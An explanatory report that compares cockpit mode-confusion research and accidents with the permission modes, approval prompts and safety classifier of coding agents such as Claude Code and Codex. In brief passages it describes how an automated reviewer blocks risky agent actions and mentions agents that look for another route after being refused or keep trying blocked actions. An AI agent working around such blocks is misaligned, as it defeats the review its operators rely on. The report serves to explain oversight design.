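# Cockpit mode confusion and the permission modes of coding agents

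## Autopilot modes and coding-agent permission modes

A mode is one of several mutually exclusive ways a machine can behave. On a digital watch, for example, the same button may advance the hour in one mode and start the stopwatch in another, so a wearer who has lost track of the mode may start the stopwatch when they meant to change the hour. Aircraft autopilots have many more modes, and pilots sometimes lose track of them. Cockpit researchers use the term "mode confusion" both when a pilot is wrong about which mode the automation is in and when a pilot knows the mode but is wrong about what the automation does in it.

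Programmers, like pilots, now supervise automation through modes, and this report calls both of them operators. A coding agent is a program in which an AI language model reads, edits and runs software on someone's behalf. Several of these products let the operator choose a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions run without approval, which need approval and which the software blocks. An operator who mistakes one permission mode for another has made an error that many pilots would recognise. How far the resemblance goes is an open question. No published study appears to have compared the cockpit categories with coding agents one by one, so any comparison has to rest on the documented behaviour of the two systems.

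### The flight guidance system

The autopilot modes relevant here belong to the flight guidance system. This system compares the aircraft's measured position, speed and orientation with those the crew want, and computes commands for pitch (nose up or down) and roll (banking the wings to turn) that reduce the difference. When the crew engage the autopilot itself, it converts these commands into movements of the control surfaces. With the autopilot off, the commands can still appear on a screen as cues for the pilot to follow by hand.

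*Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) divides the flight guidance system into control laws and mode logic. A control law calculates a pitch or roll command, for example to hold a heading or an altitude. The mode logic determines which laws apply at any moment, based on the crew's selections, requests from the flight management system (the computer that holds the planned route) and the current state of the aircraft.

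Lateral modes control roll and vertical modes control pitch. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) describes a system with five main lateral modes, including Heading Hold, which keeps the aircraft pointing in one direction, and Navigation, which follows a navigation source. Its six vertical modes include Vertical Speed, for a steady climb or descent, and Altitude Hold. While the guidance display is on, exactly one lateral mode and one vertical mode are active. If the crew deselect the active mode without choosing another, a default mode takes its place.

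A mode can also be armed, meaning that it waits for some condition before becoming active. Suppose an aircraft is flying with Heading Hold active, and the crew want to join a course a few miles ahead. They press the navigation switch, which arms Navigation, but the flight path does not change yet because Heading Hold still supplies the roll commands. When the aircraft is close enough to the course, Navigation becomes active, Heading Hold turns off and the aircraft turns. Joshi and colleagues split the active state of some modes into capture, while the aircraft manoeuvres onto the course, and track, while it stays there.

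Pilots select modes on the Flight Control Panel, which has labelled switches (HDG for heading, NAV for navigation, ALT for altitude), a wheel for vertical speed or pitch, and a bar that disconnects the autopilot. Lamps beside a switch light up when its mode is selected. Joshi and colleagues count a mode as selected whether it is armed or active, so pilots cannot tell from the lamps alone which mode is steering. The names of the active lateral and vertical modes appear along the top of the Primary Flight Display, which also shows the horizon, airspeed and altitude. In aviation, announcing the mode this way is called annunciation.

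All this is simpler than a real cockpit. Miller and Potts analyse a specification that the avionics firm Collins wrote as a research example for a business jet or small commuter aircraft. It does not describe any aircraft in service, and it omits the more complex vertical navigation modes of recent aircraft and the response to failed sensors.

### The coding agent

A coding agent works in a loop. The operator types a request, and the model proposes an action, such as reading a file, editing it, or running a command in the shell (a text interface for running programs). The software around the model either carries out the action, refuses it, or shows an approval prompt and waits for the operator. The model then receives the result or the refusal and proposes its next action. The loop continues until the model reports that the job is finished.

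The permission decision happens outside the model, which matters because the model may not follow instructions. If a project file contains the line "never push to the main branch", the model may still try to push, but a rule in the software that refuses the push command will block the attempt. Soldani (2026) calls this distinction the foundation of his book, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, writing that instructions influence what the agent attempts but neither grant nor revoke access.

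Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had six permission modes in November 2026. Each mode sets a baseline, to which the operator can add rules that allow, refuse or always ask about particular actions. A rule that refuses an action holds in every mode, with an exception for some extensions that the operator has installed. A sandbox separately limits which files and network addresses an action can reach once it runs, whoever approved it. These details change quickly. Soldani checked his handbook against version 2.1.322 on 12 November 2026 and advises readers to repeat the check before relying on it. He worked mainly from Anthropic's documentation, so his handbook is good evidence of what the company promises but weaker evidence of what the program does on a given machine.

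### Six modes and one failing test

In an ordinary job, a programmer opens Claude Code in a project folder and asks it to fix a failing test for the date parser. The agent has to read the test and the code it covers, run the test to see the error, change a line or two, and run the test again. This example assumes no added rules and no sandbox.

In Manual mode (`default` in configuration files), Claude Code lets the agent read files in the working folder and run read-only commands without a prompt. Running the test is not read-only, so it triggers the first prompt. The edit triggers a second, which lets the operator see the change before it happens, as with every change in this mode. Repeating the test triggers a third, and there will be more prompts if the fix is wrong.

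In plan mode, the agent reads and explores, and Claude Code blocks edits to the source code until the operator approves a plan, except in terminal sessions where the operator has made bypassPermissions available. The agent can still run the test. Under the default settings, a second model reviews such commands if auto mode is available to the session; otherwise, Claude Code asks the operator for permission. The agent then writes a plan. For example, it might explain that the parser reads the month before the day and propose swapping two fields. The operator can send the plan back for more work, approve it and check each edit by hand, or approve it and let auto mode handle the rest. Either approval ends plan mode, so the edit takes place in Manual or auto mode, and the agent will not write a plan for the next request unless the operator switches back.

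In auto mode, the same job can go from request to passing test without a permission prompt. File reads and edits in the working folder run without review, and the test command goes to the classifier, a second model that reviews proposed actions in place of the operator. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or appear to result from hostile text the agent has read. Along with each action to review, Claude Code sends the classifier the operator's messages and the agent's earlier actions, but it leaves out the results of those actions so that text on a malicious web page cannot reach the classifier directly.

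Anthropic's long list of default blocks includes deployments to production, the destruction of files that existed before the session, and force pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared code repository. Nothing on the list would block an ordinary test run. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach, and the operator gets a notification. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

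In acceptEdits mode, edits inside the working folder and seven common file commands, including those that move, copy and delete files, run without a prompt. The test command still prompts, so the programmer answers two prompts instead of the three in Manual mode. This mode suits people who prefer to review all the changes together afterwards. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses every action that would otherwise have led to a prompt. The agent could read the date parser, but it would need rules allowing the edit and the test command to finish the job. Anthropic intends this mode for automated pipelines, where nobody is present to answer prompts. In bypassPermissions mode, almost every action runs immediately, with no prompt and no classifier. A few actions, such as deleting the operator's home directory, still lead to a prompt or a refusal unless the operator has turned off that protection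 too. Anthropic recommends this mode only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, and an operator has to enable it when starting the session.

| Permission mode | What Claude Code does with the edit | What it does with the test command |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the operator | Asks the operator |
| acceptEdits | Runs it | Asks the operator |
| plan | Blocks it until the operator approves a plan | Sends it to the classifier, or asks the operator if auto mode is unavailable |
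| auto | Runs it | Sends it to the classifier |
| dontAsk | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| bypassPermissions | Runs it | Runs it |

In the terminal, the operator presses Shift+Tab to step through the modes in a fixed order, and a status bar shows the current one. The cycle always includes Manual, acceptEdits and plan. It also includes bypassPermissions if the operator enabled it at launch, and auto if auto mode is available. It never includes dontAsk, which the operator has to set when starting the program. A pilot selects Heading Hold, Navigation or Altitude Hold directly by pressing the switch labelled for that mode.

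Before version 2.1.228, Claude Code sessions started in Manual by default. Auto mode then became the default on four of Anthropic's subscription plans, and since version 2.1.283 it has been the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Judging by the version numbers Soldani recorded, the extension to every plan came between late August and mid-November 2026. Unattended sessions start in Manual, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged to give it.

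### Settings in other coding agents

OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), as of September 2026, lists three permission modes that its coding agent, Codex, shares with the ChatGPT desktop application: Ask for approval, Auto-review and Full access. Under Ask for approval, Codex edits files in the current workspace and runs routine local commands without asking, but asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. It would therefore probably fix the date parser without asking, even though the mode's name sounds like Claude Code's Manual mode. Auto-review keeps the same boundary but sends requests to cross it to a reviewing model. Full access removes both the boundary and the approval requests.

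OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026) describes separate controls behind these modes. The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically access, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. An operator can combine them in ways that a single list of modes would not show. For example, with a read-only sandbox and a policy of never asking, Codex can read files but cannot change them and will not request permission to do so. OpenAI recommends switching to read-only for people who want to plan without making changes, so Codex uses an access restriction where Claude Code uses plan mode.

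The automatic reviewers also have different workloads. Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would have needed approval anyway, so actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review. Claude Code does not use a sandbox by default, so its classifier checks most shell commands, including the test run.

Google's coding agent, Antigravity, comes in several forms, including a standalone code editor and a terminal program. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* described policies that set permissions by type of action, for organisations that run AI agents in managed developer workspaces. For files outside the agent's working folders, an administrator chooses Deny, Always ask or Allow, with Deny as the default. A separate setting governs terminal commands, and its Require review option triggers a prompt before every command. A user therefore can't describe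 what the agent may do by naming a single mode. They would need to know both settings, which someone else may have chosen.

### What a mode selects

An autopilot mode mostly determines what the machine does, while a coding agent's permission mode mostly determines when the agent consults a person. Switching an autopilot from Heading Hold to Navigation changes where the aircraft flies. If a user switches Claude Code from Manual to auto, the model may propose the same edit to a date parser, but nobody looks at it first. OpenAI similarly describes Codex's automatic reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

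The word "mostly" is needed on the software side because a mode can also change the work the model does. Plan mode instructs the model to research and propose, and auto mode nudges it to continue without asking clarifying questions. An agent that is refused one route may also look for another, so a job done in dontAsk mode can end up quite different from the same job in Manual, although the two modes differ only in what happens where a prompt would have appeared.

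Engaging the autopilot resembles changing a permission mode more closely than selecting Heading Hold or Navigation does. When the guidance display is on and the autopilot is off, the flight guidance system still computes pitch and roll commands, but the pilot must carry them out by hand. When the autopilot is engaged, the same commands move the control surfaces directly. This is close to the step from Manual to auto. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot following cues is flying continuously, while an operator at an approval prompt reads a proposal and presses a key, perhaps without much thought.

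Because the two kinds of mode select different things, errors about them come to light differently. A pilot who believes that Altitude Hold is active when Vertical Speed is active will find the aircraft climbing or descending, and the altimeter shows it. If a programmer believes that the session is in Manual when it is in auto, the agent still fixes the date parser and the test passes, just as it would have with three approvals along the way. The error may produce no symptom until the agent takes an action that the programmer would have refused, such as pushing half-finished work to the repository's main branch, which Claude Code's classifier allows by default. The programmer was relying on a prompt to check the action first, and no prompt appears. The opposite mistake does less harm. Someone who believes the session is in auto when it is in Manual comes back from lunch to find the agent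 still waiting for an answer to its first permission prompt.

Even so, pilots and programmers both have to know which mode the system is in and what that mode does. They know the mode only from a display, from memory, or by inference from what the system has just done. Miller and Potts, drawing on the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, trace mode confusion to two corresponding causes, losing track of the automation's state and having a faulty mental model of how it works. Neither cause depends on whether the mode governs a flight path or approval prompts. A programmer can forget having pressed Shift+Tab, or can read the words "plan mode" correctly and still be wrong about which commands the agent may run while it plans.

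## What mode confusion is, and how cockpit researchers classified it

### Mode errors in simple devices

The psychologist Donald Norman wrote in the 1980s that one way to make people err is to give them a device on which the right way to do something depends on the mode. A user makes a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. The early research on mode errors concerned word processors and other fairly simple devices, as Sarter and Woods recount in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993).

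*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a remote control that operates a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box. A user presses the VCR button, starts a film, and then presses mute when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because the mute button works only in TV mode. The remote has no display and its buttons do not stay down, so the user has to remember which device they selected last. If each device had its own remote, forgetting would do no harm. Sarter and Woods therefore treat a mode error as a breakdown between a person and a machine.

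Devices like this change mode only when someone operates them. Being wrong about the mode has no consequence until the person presses something. Every mode error on such a device is therefore an error of commission, meaning the person does something they should not have done.

### Automation that changes mode by itself

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, argued that Norman's account was too narrow for the modern cockpit. An autopilot can change mode by itself because the aircraft has reached a target altitude, or because the pilot's settings would become unsafe. For instance, if the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 asks for too steep a climb in Vertical Speed mode, the automation switches to Level Change mode to keep the airspeed safe. The pilot's belief about the mode then becomes false, although the pilot has not touched anything since asking for the climb.

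This allows errors of omission, in which the pilot should intervene but doesn't, and the automation keeps flying the aircraft. Sarter and Woods add that automation can now carry out long sequences of actions once engaged, so a wrong selection may have no visible effect until much later.

"Mode awareness" is the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Anticipation matters because pilots check the mode display when they expect a change, rather than continuously, so they can easily miss a change they did not expect.

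Sarter and Woods believe that an unnoticed mode change preceded the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called Open Descent, in which the engines go to idle, the automation ignores programmed altitude limits, and the aircraft maintains speed by descending. Pilots could enter it by pulling one of two knobs in the right circumstances. They could also enter it by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude without knowing that the aircraft was so close to the earlier target. He had no reason to expect a mode change and probably did not check for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

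### Error, confusion and surprise

Researchers use three overlapping terms for events like this. A mode error is something a person does or fails to do, and mode confusion is the mistaken belief behind it. An automation surprise, as Campos and Harrison (2001) define it, happens when the system behaves differently than its operator expects. Joshi and colleagues, however, treat "automation surprises" as a more general name for mode confusion, and Andre and Degani call the phrase common but ill-defined.

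Confusion, error and surprise are worth separating because each can occur without the others. A pilot may be wrong about the mode for an hour and land without acting on the mistake. A pilot who is right about the mode may still be surprised when a sensor fails. At Bangalore the confusion began when the mode changed, the pilots then failed to intervene, and they were surprised only at the end. A surprise often ends the confusion, since the operator learns that something is wrong. Counting surprises therefore misses the cases in which the operator never found out. Those cases may well include programmers who wrongly believe that a coding agent is in Manual mode.

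### Two ways to be wrong about plan mode

Miller and Potts give two causes of mode confusion: losing track of the automation's state and having a faulty model of its behaviour. Either can lead a developer using Claude Code into trouble through the same belief, such as "Plan mode is on, so nothing will change while I'm at lunch."

This developer may have lost track of the mode. Earlier, they asked for a plan to fix the date parser, approved it, and chose to let auto mode carry it out. Approving the plan ended plan mode. They now type "remove support for two-digit years", expecting another plan, and walk away. When they come back, the agent has rewritten part of the parser. They know what plan mode does, but it was no longer on. Typing the request was an error of commission, and walking away without checking was an error of omission.

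Alternatively, plan mode is on and the developer has read the status bar correctly, but thinks an agent in plan mode can only read files and write text. While researching the plan, the agent runs the project's tests with the classifier's approval, and the tests clear a local database the developer was using.

One could tell these cases apart by asking each developer which mode was active. The developer with the rewritten parser would answer wrongly, while the developer with the empty database would answer correctly but had misunderstood what the mode label meant. A larger label might have saved the parser, but it would only have reassured the second developer, who needed a better explanation of plan mode or a plan mode that did not run tests.

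The two causes reinforce each other. Sarter and Woods point out that poor feedback about the automation's state also keeps pilots from learning through experience how it works. A developer whose tests have never damaged anything could use plan mode for months without finding out that it runs those tests.

### Six features of the design

In 1997 Leveson and her colleagues listed six kinds of automation design that had led to mode confusion. They drew on Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots, but looked for the cause in the software and its controls. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, later applied the list to a descent system loosely based on that of the MD-11 airliner. They invented many of the details, so their examples do not describe the real aircraft. The table combines some of these examples with others from Sarter and Woods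 and from Joshi and colleagues.

| Category | What the design does | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interpretation errors | Treats the same entry differently in different modes, or gives the same output for different conditions | Pilots enter vertical speed and descent angle through one display, where 2,500 feet per minute looks much like 2.5 degrees |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Requires different actions for similar tasks | A message about flying too fast requires the pilot to act, but a matching message about flying too slowly does not |
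| Indirect mode changes | Changes mode without an explicit command from the operator | The automation interrupts a descent because the aircraft is too fast |
| Operator authority limits | Ignores or overrides some of the operator's commands | Once the aircraft is locked on to its approach path, pressing the approach switch again does not cancel the mode |
| Unintended side effects | Adds an effect that the operator did not anticipate | Entering a new target value also changes the mode |
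| Lack of appropriate feedback | Gives the operator too little information about what the automation is doing | The main display signals the loss of a guidance beam only by removing the indicator for it |

The first name in the table, "interpretation errors", is misleading because it suggests that the fault lies with the user. Rodriguez and colleagues call the same category "ambiguous interfaces", which describes the design. In the classic example, according to Rodriguez's 2000 thesis, a word processor's user believes they are inserting text, but the program is waiting for commands and treats what they type as instructions.

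Inconsistency can be subtler, as in the system that Rodriguez and colleagues modelled. The message "ADD DRAG" appears when the aircraft is more than five knots too fast, and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. "REDUCE DRAG" appears when the aircraft is more than five knots too slow, but the pilot doesn't have to do anything, because the automation adds thrust if the speed falls to ten knots below the target. The messages look like opposite instructions, so a pilot who learns from one whether to act will misjudge the other.

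The six categories describe features that may cause confusion, but finding one does not show that anyone has been confused. Pilots who meet the same indirect mode change on every flight, for example, may come to expect it. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore leave it to human-factors experts to judge whether a feature they have found is dangerous. Similarly, Claude Code's switch out of plan mode when the operator approves a plan could confuse developers, but only evidence about developers can show whether it does.

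A single event can also fall into more than one category. In the MD-11-like system, an aircraft following a programmed descent may be flying faster than a speed limit that applies below a certain altitude. If it is still too fast 750 feet above that altitude, the automation enters a mode called Descent Path Overspeed and levels the aircraft, then resumes the descent once the speed is three knots below the limit. This is an indirect mode change because the pilot did not command it. It also involves a lack of feedback, because the part of the display that shows the active mode stays the same throughout and the pilot gets only a message on another screen about exceeding the speed limit. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing when the descent stops and restarts, which would improve the feedback but leave the indirect change in place.

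The Bangalore accident is even harder to classify. The change to Open Descent was a side effect of selecting an altitude. It was also indirect, because nobody had selected that mode itself. The design could be called inconsistent too, because the same selection had different results depending on the aircraft's height. A count of incidents by category would therefore depend heavily on how the person counting treated such overlaps.

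### Billings's list and Degani's levels

Charles Billings, who wrote NASA's guidelines on human-centred aviation automation, drew up a broader list. Miller and Potts give his five sources of mode confusion as complexity, brittleness, opacity, literalism and training. Opacity means that the automation doesn't adequately display what it is doing, which is close to Leveson's lack of feedback. Billings used complexity mainly to mean the number of modes and the interactions between them, so it is more of a background condition that makes indirect changes and side effects more likely. Training concerns the pilots rather than the machine.

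Brittleness and literalism have no clear counterpart among Leveson's six categories. A brittle system responds badly at the margins of its operating range, and a literal one cannot respond correctly to situations its designers did not anticipate. Either can surprise an operator who knows which mode is active. Leveson's list is easier to apply to a specification, however, because an engineer can search a design for every mode change that needs no command but has no obvious point at which to stop searching for "complexity".

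Asaf Degani approached the subject by classifying how a person and a machine share control. Andre and Degani illustrate this with a car's cruise control, which has five levels:

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored but not engaged | Controls the speed |
| 4 | Engaged | Overrides it with the accelerator |
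| 5 | Engaged and controlling the speed | Does nothing |

Degani had experienced level 4 himself. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for about ten miles, and by then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down as it approached an intersection. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

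The controls looked the same at levels 2 and 4, but the car would have continued to slow down only at level 2. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have predicted the car's behaviour from its controls. He would have had to remember what he had done ten miles earlier. People can therefore lose track of a mode without being careless, because some designs give them no way to check it.

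Rodriguez and colleagues say that Degani's criteria for detecting mode confusion are a subset of their own. They are not neutral, but the cruise control example supports their claim, because the return to level 5 is an indirect mode change with inadequate feedback. Degani's levels still add useful information, because they describe what the person is doing as well as what the machine is doing. This makes them suitable for permission modes, which differ mainly in how much the operator reviews.

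### Incident reports and surveys

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary incident reports from pilots and others in aviation. A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found 184 incidents in the system that involved mode awareness problems. Miller and Potts report that 74% of the errors concerned vertical navigation. This fits the view that the modes controlling climb and descent are especially hard to follow, but pilots may also be more likely to report a missed altitude than a missed turn. It is also hard to tell from the division into vertical and lateral errors which of Leveson's six features was responsible.

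In 1999 the Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation published a survey of 1,268 pilots, which Joshi and colleagues cite. 73% of the pilots said they had inadvertently selected a wrong mode, and 61% agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise. But a pilot who selected a wrong mode once and corrected it immediately counts toward the 73% just as much as one who does it every month. Pressing the wrong switch also becomes mode confusion only if the pilot goes on believing that they pressed the right one.

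Neither source gives an accident rate. Nobody knows how many similar events went unreported to NASA, or on how many flights they could have occurred, and a survey question about whether something has ever happened doesn't measure how often it happens. Joshi and colleagues also cite a safety team that recommended 536 measures against loss of control in flight. The team ranked better training on automated systems sixth and better feedback from the automation 22nd, which reflects an informed judgement about priorities but doesn't measure risk.

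### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

Sarter and Woods had more direct evidence. They first collected airline pilots' accounts of times the automation had surprised them, and watched other pilots train for aircraft with computerised cockpits. They then built a simulated flight around the difficulties they had found. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, in a stationary Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown that model in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on it. The flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco lasted about an hour. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures.

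Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. But when Sarter and Woods asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 did not say they would disconnect the autothrottle, which moves the throttles automatically. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles towards takeoff power, so if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Of the four who included this step, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

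Three of the pilots who got this wrong could explain the autothrottle's behaviour correctly, but had not used what they knew. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, and it makes losing track of a mode harder to separate from misunderstanding it. A developer may likewise be able to explain that approving a plan ends plan mode, and still type the next request as if plan mode were on.

Pilots also had trouble anticipating what the automation would do. Only one could predict the full sequence of mode indications during the takeoff roll, and five knew when the mode for abandoning a landing would become available. Seven knew no way to leave approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to its path, which they might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Six thought pressing the approach switch again would work.

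Late in the flight, the observer switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing something from a screen is a poor way to signal a problem. A programmer waiting for an approval prompt that never appears faces the same difficulty.

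Experience helped with some tasks. Pilots sometimes entered a new target, such as an altitude, and then forgot to activate a mode that would fly towards it. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times in total, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots, who did it once each. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were treating the automation like a human colleague, who would understand that a new target was meant to be reached. But experienced pilots also struggled with the unusual situations. Five of the 14, and all six trainees, could not say what would happen if they asked for too steep a climb in Vertical Speed mode.

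These figures come from 20 volunteers, one type of aircraft and a flight designed to expose known difficulties, so they do not show how often pilots make such mistakes in service. Several of the results are also based on answers to questions. For example, nobody actually abandoned a takeoff at 40 knots. But the study could reveal problems that incident reports tend to miss. Most pilots rarely have to abandon a takeoff, so a misunderstanding about the autothrottle may go unnoticed until they do.

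## Mode changes the operator did not command

Indirect mode changes are those the automation makes without an explicit command from the operator. The word "explicit" matters because operators are often doing something when the mode changes. The pilot at Bangalore gave a command when he selected a lower altitude, and the design attached an extra effect to it. In an indirect change, the automation switches modes whenever certain conditions hold, whatever caused them, and the operator may not have touched anything.

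Confusion may be easier to prevent when the mode change is a side effect of pressing a switch, because a designer can put a warning beside the switch and an instructor can teach pilots to check the display after pressing it. When the mode changes because of the aircraft's speed, or because a count of blocked actions has reached three, there is no switch to label and no obvious time to check.

### A descent that stops and restarts

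To put numbers on the Descent Path Overspeed example from Rodriguez and colleagues, suppose the speed limit is 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and the aircraft is still flying at 260 knots when it reaches 10,750 feet. The automation displays a message about the speed limit, makes 10,000 feet the new target altitude and levels the aircraft. When the aircraft slows to 247 knots, the automation clears the message and resumes the descent.

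Speed and altitude alone triggered both mode changes, and the mode display stayed the same. The pilot could see from the altimeter that the aircraft had levelled off, but might conclude that the descent was over and be surprised when it restarted. The message indicated that the aircraft was too fast, but not that the descent had stopped or would restart by itself.

Rodriguez and colleagues found a possible second case in the same system. The display shows whether the programmed descent profile is engaged, but not what can change that besides the pilot's own command. A pilot could read the current state correctly and still be unable to predict when it would change.

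### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam from Istanbul with 135 people on board made a mode change its pilots had not commanded. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. The left altimeter gave a height of -8 feet when the aircraft was about 2,000 feet up. It marked the reading as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it instead of switching to the right altimeter.

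The autothrottle had a mode called "retard flare", which reduces the engines to idle just before the wheels touch the runway. It becomes active when four conditions hold:

- the radio altimeter reads less than 27 feet;
- the flaps are extended by more than 12.5 degrees;
- the autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed;
- the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

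The crew were above the ideal path to the runway, so they left Altitude Hold and selected Vertical Speed mode to descend to it. This normally puts the autothrottle into a mode that holds the selected speed. But with the altimeter reading -8 feet, all four conditions were now met, so the throttles moved to idle instead. The word "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' main displays.

The crew wanted idle power at first because they had to lose height and speed together. According to Dekker's study for the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), the aircraft behaved as they expected for about 70 seconds. The speed then fell below the selected 144 knots, at about 750 feet, while they were working through the landing checklist. The autopilot, which used the correct altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the path. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet, the control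 columns shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose most of their lift.

The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still active and pulled them back. The captain took control, and one of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle while the throttles were at idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, the crew selected full thrust, but the aircraft had already stalled and was only about 350 feet above the ground. It crashed into a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

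The throttles moved when the crew selected Vertical Speed. Dekker says that the mode changed because the conditions for it were met, not as an extra effect of the command. The Board's list supports him. The same selection would not have triggered the landing mode if the altimeter had been correct, and with the faulty altimeter, joining the path to the runway directly from Altitude Hold would also have triggered it. The crew's command still supplied the final condition, so this case has features of both categories.

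The safety pilot, who was observing the flight, mentioned the altimeter failure, and the captain confirmed it. But the pilots' manuals and training did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. The display didn't help much, because it also showed "RETARD" for a less dangerous autothrottle mode.

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the crew had failed to monitor the airspeed and nose angle, and had not carried out the stall recovery correctly. Dekker puts more weight on how hard it is to notice that something has not happened, here that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down. Both accounts fit the evidence. The crew could have read their speed from the display, but they had little reason to suspect that the autothrottle had stopped controlling it.

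The same aircraft had gone into the landing mode too early on each of the previous two days. Both crews disconnected the autothrottle and continued safely, so the mode change did not make a crash inevitable. Neither crew recorded the event in the maintenance log, because the problem had not recurred on the return flight or could not be reproduced on the ground. Operators who correct an uncommanded change may leave no record of it, and the same could easily happen with coding agents.

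### When auto mode pauses

Claude Code can also pause auto mode without a command from the operator. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, auto mode pauses after the classifier blocks actions three times in a row or 20 times in total, and Claude Code starts showing approval prompts again. If the operator approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

Suppose a developer leaves a session in auto mode and asks the agent to tidy the project after fixing the date parser. The agent tries to reset the files to the last saved version, then delete files not tracked by version control, then discard changes the developer had set aside. By default, the classifier blocks all three commands because they could destroy unsaved work. The developer now gets a prompt, although they have not changed the mode.

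After a certain number of blocked actions, Claude Code starts asking the developer about actions that auto mode would have handled alone. Anthropic calls this a pause, not a switch to Manual, but it is a mode change if a mode is a set of behaviours. The change is also indirect, because the count of blocked actions triggers it.

The return to auto mode is harder to classify. It follows the operator's approval, but the prompt asks about one command, and an operator who approves only to run that command gets the mode change as a side effect. Another operator who knows the rule can approve the same prompt in order to return to auto mode. Both press the same key, so the system can't distinguish between them.

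The limit of 20 could be especially puzzling because the total accumulates over the whole session and resets only when it triggers a pause. The twentieth block could come hours after the first, so the prompts can seem to return because of a single blocked command. Operators cannot change either threshold.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. According to the current documentation, however, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. Going back to auto mode after one approval is convenient and probably harmless if the classifier has merely failed to recognise a company's own server. But one approval is weak evidence that an agent persistently trying to do something dangerous no longer needs watching.

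### Starts in Manual and changes by administrators

Events outside a session can also put it in a mode its operator does not expect. When a setting or the built-in default selects auto mode but auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code starts the session in Manual. Auto mode may be unavailable because the chosen model does not support it or because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off on its servers. In the second case, it stays off until the session ends, even if the service recovers.

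The session started in Manual, so strictly speaking its mode never changed. But someone who used auto mode yesterday may assume that today's session is in auto mode too. How easily they discover the mistake can depend on the interface. In organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, sessions start in Manual unless someone has chosen another mode. The terminal program there shows a message saying that auto mode is not the default, but the VS Code extension shows no notice.

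An administrator can change the mode during a session too. If an organisation turns off auto mode, a session running in it leaves auto mode when the new setting arrives and displays "auto mode disabled by settings". Before version 2.1.251, running sessions kept auto mode until they ended. The newer behaviour gives administrators quicker control, but a developer can lose auto mode halfway through a job.

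Someone other than the person supervising the agent commanded this change. In his 2000 thesis, Rodriguez describes models that allow for such cases by recording who is currently supervising a controller. For instance, a flight control computer may take instructions from both the pilot and the flight management computer, and poor coordination between them can cause mode errors. An administrator and a developer can have the same problem, made harder because the administrator probably can't see what the agent is doing when the setting takes effect.

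Operators may also change the mode themselves while an earlier decision is pending. Suppose the classifier is still reviewing the test command when the developer presses Shift+Tab to switch from auto to Manual. If the classifier then approves the command, Claude Code discards the approval, because Manual mode would not have sent the command to the classifier, and asks the developer instead. If the new mode is dontAsk, Claude Code refuses the command. Without this rule, the test could run just after the developer had switched to Manual to check commands themselves.

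The operator did command this change, but the rule stops it from later having an effect the operator did not command. The rule also gives priority to the newest instruction, unlike the autothrottle on flight 1951, which pulled the throttles back after the first officer had pushed them forward.

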